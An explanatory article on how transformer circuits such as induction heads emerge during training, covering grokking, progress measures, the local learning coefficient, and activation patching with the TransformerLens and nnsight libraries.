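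*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On synthetic sequences, the two smaller models then performed at chance, and the largest performed much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are especially well suited to synthetic sequences, so the result may not extend to in-context learning in ordinary text.

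### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found that a sharp rise in the score can reflect something more complicated than one component suddenly appearing. The researchers could intervene during the training of their small model, a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model saw two labeled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a third image that matched one of them. For a long time, it only guessed between the two labels. Then its loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

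All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. The heads' contributions add up, and the model has more induction heads than the task requires. Ablating one head at a time can therefore understate their importance, as Olsson and colleagues had also noted. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active, it still learned to solve the task, but more slowly.

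To explain the sudden drop, they used a method called clamping, which holds part of the computation at a chosen value throughout training while the rest learns. The reasoning is easiest to follow with three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², training pushes a upwards with a force of

(1 − abc) · bc

When all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. When the three numbers are trained together, each changes slowly while the others are small and faster as they grow, so the loss stays flat for a while and then suddenly falls. With b and c clamped at 1, the loss falls smoothly from the start.

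The transformer behaved in much the same way. When Singh and colleagues clamped only the previous-token attention pattern, the loss still dropped suddenly. When they clamped the whole matching operation, so that the model had to learn only copying, the loss followed a smooth exponential curve. When they clamped copying instead, so that the model had to learn all of the matching, a short plateau and a quick drop remained. The curve came closer to an exponential only when they also clamped the previous-token step. They concluded that the drop comes from the interaction of three parts: recording the previous token, matching the query to that record, and copying the label. More character classes delayed the matching, and more possible labels delayed the copying.

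The smooth curves come from clamped runs, so they don't show that each part grows steadily before the drop in an ordinary run. Progress measures try to answer the separate question of whether a researcher could measure hidden progress in an ordinary run. The task is also far simpler than language modeling.

Other work has studied what determines when induction heads emerge. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified transformer and task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that only three account for the emergence of the head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Predicting which heads will form the circuit seems harder. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied three-layer models with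 one head per layer, where any two heads could form the circuit, and found that the size of the initial weights did not simply predict which pair would. In public Pythia checkpoints, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) likewise could not reliably identify the future previous-token head from its weights before it formed.

Two studies changed the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the samples that most influenced induction heads and found them evenly distributed over training, even though the heads' scores jumped. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step window around the jump. *Patterning* (2026) changed the weight of tokens associated with the induction pattern during training. Suppressing them almost entirely prevented induction heads, while a higher weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead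 of the usual one or two. The two results are compatible if the circuit depends on the total amount of repetition in the training data and not on any particular batch.

### In-context learning can disappear

Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning persist once it had formed, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that it doesn't always persist. They also used labelled characters, but each character kept the same label throughout training. A 12-layer transformer could therefore answer either by copying a label from its context or by recalling a label memorised in its weights (in-weights learning).

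Separate tests distinguished the two strategies. One assigned new random labels within each prompt, so that only copying could work, and the other left the matching character out of the context, so that only memory could work. Accuracy on the first test rose and later fell, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have shown that the model was switching from copying to memory.

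An earlier study of the same set-up stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas Singh, Chan and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper models did not reliably keep in-context learning for longer. More character classes slowed its decline, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline. The paper offers initial evidence that the two strategies compete for the model's capacity.

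It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The default task had only 32,000 image–label pairs, which the model saw repeatedly, whereas the models in the 2022 study never saw the same training data twice. Memorisation cannot replace copying nearly as fully when the text keeps introducing new names and phrases.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

"In-context learning" can also mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The 2022 study mostly measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens and took it as a general indicator of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the heads that support learning from examples differ from those that reduce loss on later tokens.

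Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals. To score a head, the researchers average its output over many such prompts, then insert that average into a prompt with the capitals shuffled. The more this raises the probability the model gives the correct capital, the higher the head's function-vector score.

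Across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score overlapped little or not at all. The scores were still correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that carried task information. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads and removed induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. But induction heads affected the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used more than function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size. The evidence therefore supports the original claim better for that loss difference than for few-shot learning in large models.

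Induction heads appeared much earlier in training than function-vector heads. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. This is a version of the correspondence problem for whole components, because a head can keep its place in the network while its function changes. A label from an early checkpoint may therefore be wrong later.

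Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that replaces it. Induction appears first, which fits this idea, but the explanation may instead be that heads that easily learn one function also easily learn another. To test this, researchers could suppress induction heads during training by re-weighting tokens, as in *Patterning*, and check whether function-vector heads still form.

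## Grokking and measures of hidden progress, 2022–2025

A model's behaviour can change suddenly after its internal computation has changed gradually for a long time. The clearest example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic. These networks soon get every training example right but stay near chance on unseen examples. Thousands of steps later, their test accuracy jumps to nearly 100%. Accuracy and loss don't show beforehand that the jump is coming. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to generalise or might never do so.

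Researchers therefore looked for progress measures, numbers that change smoothly before the jump and are causally linked to it. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, guided by a theory of how networks learn one task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead worked out what a trained network computes and measured how much of that computation was present at earlier training steps.

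### Addition on a circle

Their network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all the training pairs at each step, and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to near 100% after about 10,000 steps.

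The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding a number becomes a rotation and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. It does this at several frequencies. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

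sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output matrices use these two values to score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network takes a weighted sum of these scores over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The calculation is easy to follow with a modulus of 5. Take 3 + 4, whose remainder is 2. At k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and the sines −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits on the circle. The scores for the five candidates, with a second frequency added, are:

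| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Multiple frequencies matter even more in the real network, which has 113 candidates. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score about 0.998, but which two depends on the frequency, so summing over frequencies separates them from the right answer.

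Nanda and colleagues first found signs of this algorithm in the weights and activations. Only six frequencies were substantially present in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network used five of them. In 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency explained most of each neuron's activity. The researchers also ran ablations, because these patterns could have been a by-product of some other computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The MLP affects the logits mainly through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

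### Restricted and excluded loss

These ablations became two progress measures. Restricted loss is computed from only the parts of the logits that belong to the five key frequencies, plus a constant, so it measures how well the addition circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them. A low excluded loss therefore points to memorisation, and a rising one means that the network has come to depend on the addition circuit.

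| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The test loss stayed flat for 8,000 steps while the circuit formed. Test performance jumped afterwards, while the network was discarding its memorised answers, which had presumably been outweighing the circuit's output on unseen pairs. Restricted loss began falling well before the test loss did, although its curve also bends when the test loss starts to drop.

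The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. In further experiments, the arithmetic networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, their training and test losses fell together.

### Why the network abandons a solution that works

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why training would replace memorised answers that already fit every training example. Even after the answers are right, the loss falls slightly whenever the correct logits grow. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

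The penalty on the weights is proportional to their squared norm. If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 5 to produce certain logits and the generalising circuit needs only 3 to produce the same logits, their penalties are in the ratio 25 to 9. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. For grokking to occur, the network must also learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Otherwise test accuracy would rise along with training accuracy.

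The theory also predicts that grokking should fail below a critical dataset size. Memorising each extra training example requires a larger parameter norm, while a rule that already covers the example requires no increase. Below the critical size, memorisation should therefore need the smaller norm. To check the premise, the researchers trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in these networks, but not in networks that used the addition algorithm.

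They then took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed from 100% to near zero, and the threshold hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. They had predicted both results from the theory. Nobody had reported this "ungrokking" before, so it is better evidence for the theory than an explanation of already known curves would be. They also looked for networks that would settle at partial generalisation near the critical size. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, which shows little more than that it can happen.

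The theory's main weakness is that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a built-in tendency similar to weight decay, but they did not test this. They also doubt that language models should show such clean transitions, because a language model has many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, rather than one fast group and one slow group. They propose that the same competition explains why regularisation seemed to preserve in-context learning in the experiments with labelled characters, since copying a label from the context is a general rule, unlike memorising labels.

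### Internal precursors in language models

Researchers have found internal changes in language models that came before the behaviour they support. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. Some of its attention heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from a verb to its object. To measure this syntactic attention structure, they used the heads' attention to guess which word each word depends on, then compared the guesses with an annotated parse.

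In all three runs, this score jumped at the start of a steep drop in loss that lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Accuracy on the BLiMP benchmark began to rise later in the same drop. This benchmark tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

To test whether the structure was needed, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attending to grammatical neighbours during training. After 100,000 steps, BLiMP accuracy was 67%, compared with 74% in the normal model and 50% by chance. The structure therefore seems necessary for part of the model's grammatical ability, and the model learned other ways to do the rest. However, a word's grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words for predicting it, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from losing access to them rather than from losing syntax as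 such.

Rewarding the structure throughout training left BLiMP accuracy at 74% and raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly, to 1.75, but this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy early in training.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a precursor during a period when performance did not improve. They trained a model with 44 million non-embedding parameters on invented biographies and tested it on new wordings, so that it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the best level possible without knowledge of individuals. It learned who was born where only after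 this plateau.

The plateau may occur because the model must train on several biographies of the same person before it learns that the details belong to that person. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which supports this explanation. The researchers also suspected that the model was learning where to attend. Until an attention head attends from the birthplace back to the name, the error signal reaches mostly irrelevant words, and the layers that process the name learn little from it.

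To test this, they saved checkpoints of one model, then trained new models from scratch, each using the attention patterns of one checkpoint throughout training. A model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones, and those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones. At those steps, the original model attended mainly to words that identify the type of fact, such as "born", and neglected the name. The experiment shows that attention patterns were improving while the loss was flat, and that this improvement sped up later learning. It does not identify the exact circuit, although attention to names also rose during the plateau.

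Grokking does not carry over directly to ordinary pretraining, which has no fixed set of examples that the model fits perfectly before generalising. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) divided grammatical test items by whether their phrases had already appeared in the model's training data. In models of 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy rose first on items whose phrases had appeared and later on the rest. The models' attention and internal representations of grammar also changed around this transition.

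### Can the metric create the jump?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, which would explain them without reference to circuits.

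*Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the argument that a non-linear metric such as xⁿ, sampled at only a few model sizes, can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the average score is p⁵, which rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. With a smoother measure, such as the probability of each token, the apparent jump disappears.

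This is a good reason to distrust a jump in accuracy alone, but some sudden changes remain after the correction. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters and plotted their scores against pretraining loss. On two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths problems, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, which is continuous. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the finding is a weaker claim than a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that discontinuities also remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

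Those studies compare models at different losses or sizes. Chen and colleagues looked within single training runs and found that the breaks in BERT remained under continuous metrics, and also when plotted against the size of the weights instead of training steps. Grokking is another clear example of a sudden change in a continuous metric, because the test loss drops abruptly. Schaeffer's argument concerns how outputs are scored, whereas the smooth quantity in grokking was inside the network, and researchers could see it only after decomposing the logits.

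### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss works only for a network whose algorithm researchers already understand, but they can use the local learning coefficient without that knowledge. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. The coefficient describes how freely the weights around a checkpoint can vary without raising the loss, and a low value means they can vary in many ways. Researchers also read it as a measure of the model's complexity.

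The definition uses volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient, leaving out a logarithmic factor that some cases require. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε run from −√ε to √ε. The length is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the valley floor is flatter, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Halving ε shrinks the first range to 71% of its length and the second only to 84%. A weight that does not affect the loss at all adds nothing to λ.

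Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint w*, they make noisy moves that tend to stay near it and at low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't one. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

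In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in each stage. By step 900, the model predicted the next token from the current one alone. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Previous-token heads then formed by step 8,500, followed by induction heads by step 17,000. The researchers found no notable change in the last stage.

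The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so by this measure the model became simpler, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They did the same analysis on a transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its context. The coefficient dropped sharply in the later stages of training, when the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalisation went to zero. Although the title uses the word "drives", Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. The coefficient also does not show what changed, so they used measures built for mechanisms such as induction heads to identify the changes.

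Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for a single attention head by varying only that head's weights. In the same kind of model, the heads' curves began alike and then separated, and automatically grouping the curves matched the heads' functions. Heads with simple rules, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many short token sequences. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary training data, but one had a clearly higher value when the researchers measured the loss on code, so they predicted that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablations supported this, as removing that head mostly hurt the model's predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

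### From hindsight to forecasts

Most of these measures explain a transition only after it has happened. Computing restricted loss requires the network's final frequencies, so training has to finish first. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no criterion for predicting when the transition would occur. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that need no knowledge of the task, but they are less directly linked to any algorithm. Even a measure that rises before every known transition may also rise in runs where the network never gains the ability, and researchers rarely include such runs.

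*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested a rule for predicting when induction would appear during training. When the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10, the rule forecast that induction would appear 975 steps later, give or take 150. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the models acquired it in almost the same order as they reached the 0.10 threshold (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. Howe then applied the rule, with no further changes, to 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of them.

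The tests also showed how such a rule fails. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten models that could not develop induction. The alarm went off for all ten. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the precursor removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, placing the alarm at about 84% of the time to emergence. In separate work on grokking, Howe abandoned a measure that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning after it raised false alarms on new runs.

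These results come from a single-author preprint, and the successful forecasts were for an ability whose precursor Olsson and colleagues had already identified. Howe also found that previous-token heads appear before induction in public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. But all five Pythia models in the comparison acquired induction at about the same token count, so they cannot be used to test whether the rule would predict differences between runs at that scale. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities with known precursors.

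## The TransformerLens library and activation patching, from 2022

To measure restricted loss or ablate an induction head, a researcher has to read and change a model's activations while the model runs. Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, writes in the TransformerLens README that he became "extremely frustrated" with the open-source tools available when he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. They were good for using or training models but not for studying their internals. He released the TransformerLens library in 2022 and modelled its core features on Garcon, an Anthropic tool built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah. The grokking study and Belrose and colleagues' work on the tuned lens both used TransformerLens.

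TransformerLens is a Python library that gives researchers access to a model's intermediate vectors. Despite its name, it isn't a lens like the logit lens, which reads those vectors.

### Hook points and cached activations

A hook is a function that the user attaches to a named point in the network. The library calls the function with the current activation whenever the computation reaches that point. The function can record the activation or return a replacement, which the rest of the network uses. An ablation hook returns zeros for one head, a steering hook adds a vector, and a patching hook returns a vector saved from another run.

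TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the names of these hook points. The library numbers layers, which it calls blocks, from 0. `blocks.5.hook_in` is therefore the residual stream entering the sixth layer, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` holds that layer's attention weights. For one five-token prompt in a model of width 4,096, the stream at each layer is an array of 1 × 5 × 4,096 numbers. With many models, the library adds a start token, which shifts every position by one.

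Most experiments need only two methods. `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the logits and a cache, which is a dictionary of activations keyed by hook name. `run_with_hooks` runs a prompt while applying the user's edits to the activations.

The TransformerLens documentation describes `attn.hook_out` both as the attention layer's output and as the whole residual stream after attention. If an entry in the stream is 10 and attention adds 2, the attention output is 2 and the stream after attention is 12. A researcher can check which one the hook holds by adding its value to the transformer layer's input and the MLP's output. In a standard transformer layer, the sum equals the layer's output if the hook holds only what attention added.

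### From one implementation to a wrapper

Before version 3, TransformerLens ran every model through its own single transformer implementation, so analysis code written for one model worked on another once the model name was changed. But the maintainers had to rebuild each new architecture inside the library, and any mismatch with the original was a possible bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over from Bryce Meyer as primary maintainer in February 2026 and released 3.0 on April 17.

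The new version's main component, TransformerBridge, runs the model's original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and attaches hooks to it. For each architecture, an adapter records which parts of that code are the embedding, the attention layers, the MLPs and so on. The old loading class, HookedTransformer, works throughout the 3.x series, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it.

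The number of models TransformerLens supports has grown quickly. Meyer wrote on a grant page, Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, that version 2 supported about 200. Version 3.0 initially supported 9,000 models in 48 architectures. A September 2026 copy of the project's repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, puts the total at more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. Larson had planned to have Anthropic's Claude draft adapters, and the repository lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a change that added dozens of them.

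These counts include models that nobody has tested with the library. For example, the developers registered seven FlexOlmo checkpoints that were too large for their test machines, after testing the adapter on a tiny model with random weights. The loading software reports whether a model has passed verification, which is worth checking before starting a study.

The repository also records a bug that could easily have corrupted a comparison of checkpoints. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, could stay on in the library's attention code after training, so the same prompt could give different activations on two runs. The developers fixed it, but running each prompt twice is a quick way to detect this kind of error.

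### Loading two checkpoints the same way

For models with public training checkpoints, such as Pythia and a set from Stanford, users can request a checkpoint by its training step or its position in the list of checkpoints. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module*, the reference page for the loading function, also describes an option to pass in a model already in memory, so researchers can study a private fine-tuned model.

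The library can then rewrite the weights to make them easier to analyse without changing the model's predictions. One such step folds layer normalisation into the next matrix. Let z be the vector after the mean has gone and the division is done, γ the learned scale and β the learned offset. If the next component multiplies by W and adds b, then

W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) z + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. The library stores the two brackets on the right as the new weight and bias, so it no longer needs γ and β. With a single entry and γ = 2, β = 1, W = 3 and b = 0, the new weight is 6 and the new bias is 3. An input of z = 0.5 gives 6 either way.

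Another step, centring, changes the weights that write to the residual stream so that the entries of each written vector average zero. Layer normalisation would subtract that average anyway, but RMSNorm wouldn't, so centring isn't safe for models that use RMSNorm. The library can also centre the unembedding, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount and leaves probabilities and logit differences unchanged. Finally, it can move the constant part of an attention head's values into the layer's output bias, because attention weights sum to one.

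HookedTransformer folded and centred weights by default, while TransformerBridge leaves them as they are. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users whose analysis needs the old form, such as for direct logit attribution, should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The different defaults can distort comparisons between models. If a researcher loaded the base model with HookedTransformer and the fine-tuned model with TransformerBridge, the weight in the example above would be 6 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

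Weight processing can also go wrong. The repository documents two bugs in compatibility mode. One changed StarCoder2's log-probabilities by about 0.03, and the other caused a crash on some GLM models. The automated checks missed both because the developers had run them without the comparison that would have caught the bugs. Researchers should therefore compare each processed checkpoint's output with the raw model's before interpreting anything else.

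The tokeniser, the start token and the numerical precision also need to match. Qwen2.5-VL has no start token, so the library at one point inserted an end-of-turn marker instead, and the 3-billion-parameter model stopped generating text. Precision matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* notes that a tiny rounding error can change which MLPs the model selects and so cause a much larger error in the output. Two checkpoints loaded at different precisions could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to training.

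### Patching two checkpoints

Activation patching can test hypotheses that a lens only suggests. The course notes from Northeastern University give the example of models translating French into Chinese, where the logit lens often shows English words in the middle layers. The model may be using English as an intermediate step, or the unembedding may simply favour English tokens.

A comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version might go as follows:

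1. Choose pairs of prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one fact, such as "The capital of France is" (clean) and "The capital of Italy is" (corrupted). Check that both models answer both prompts correctly and that each answer is a single token.
2. Load both checkpoints with the same settings. In each, run the clean prompt and cache the residual stream at every layer and position.
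3. Run both prompts without edits and record logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) for each.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the cached vector from the clean run. Record the new logit difference, then repeat for every layer and position.
5. Convert the results to scores, average them over the pairs, and compare the two models' maps cell by cell.

The score is

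(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean logit difference is 3.0, the corrupted one is −1.0 and the patched one is 2.0, the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, meaning the patch closed three-quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

With 32 layers and five positions, each pair takes 160 patched runs per checkpoint. Fifty pairs and two checkpoints therefore take 16,000 short runs, which is manageable for a model that fits on one machine.

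Some cells have values that are known in advance, so they can serve as checks. Every position before the country must score 0, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and activations don't depend on later tokens. Patching the country's position before the first layer must score 1, because this turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching the final layer's output at "is" must also score 1, because the logits depend only on that vector.

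The cells between these can show around which layer the model moves information from the country's position to the last position, "is". Suppose that in the base model, the score at the country's position drops around layer 15 while the score at "is" rises. If this happens around layer 10 after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model probably moves the information earlier. To find out how, the researcher can patch the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs instead of the whole residual stream.

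Each patch here stays within one checkpoint, which avoids the correspondence problem. If fine-tuning rotates the residual stream and every component that reads from or writes to it adjusts to match, the map stays the same. The rotation would, however, affect a vector copied from one checkpoint into another.

### What can make the maps misleading

A score can change just because the model's clean or corrupted result changed. In the following invented example, the same cell is patched in a base model and in two fine-tuned versions:

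| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Gain from patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned A | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In model A, the patch adds as much as before, but the score falls because the model has become more confident on the clean prompt. In model B, fine-tuning halved all the logits, so the gain halves and the score stays the same. Neither column is enough on its own, so a study should report the clean and corrupted values as well as the map. The score is also unstable when those two values are close. If they differ by only 0.2, a random change of 0.05 moves the score by 0.25. Averaging the gains and the gaps separately, then dividing, keeps a few such pairs from dominating the result.

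The choice of metric also matters, because probabilities can hide a component that works against the right answer. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates and the logit difference falls from −5 to −7, the probability of "Paris" falls only from 0.7% to 0.1%. Zhang and Nanda compared patching methods in 2023 and recommended the logit difference partly for this reason. But the logit difference ignores every other token. A chat model might begin its answer with "The" and give both cities very little probability, so recording their combined probability is useful too.

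Zhang and Nanda also found that the way researchers corrupt a prompt can change which components seem important. Adding random noise to the embeddings can put a model in a state that no real text produces, so it is usually safer to change a word in the prompt, such as replacing one country with another. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned chat version adds a difficulty, because a bare sentence is ordinary input for the base model but unusual for the chat model, which normally sees text laid out as a conversation. Using the conversation format for both makes the input unusual for the base model instead. Running the comparison in each format would at least show whether the conclusion depends on the format.

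Backup components mainly affect ablations. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two names should end a sentence. When they removed the heads that copied the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. So if ablating a head does less damage after fine-tuning, the head may matter less, or its backups may have become stronger. Measuring the later heads' direct contributions with and without the ablation can help distinguish these explanations. In patching, two redundant heads that can each restore the answer may both score close to 1, so the scores of separate components need not add up to 1.

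### nnsight and larger models

Memory is often the main limit on this kind of work. TransformerLens loads weights at 32-bit precision by default, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 280 gigabytes for its weights alone. The researcher can save the patching scores from one checkpoint before loading the other, so the two don't have to be in memory at once, but even one may be too large. Version 3.0 initially dropped the option to split a model across several graphics processors, but later documentation lists it again.

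nnsight, another Python library, offers a way to work with models that a researcher can't run locally. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it in 2024 together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that hosts large open models on shared hardware. The user writes code that reads or replaces activations, and nnsight can run it locally or send it to NDIF, which runs the model and returns the results. NDIF also has a Logit Lens Workbench that needs no programming, which Northeastern's students use for the translation example.

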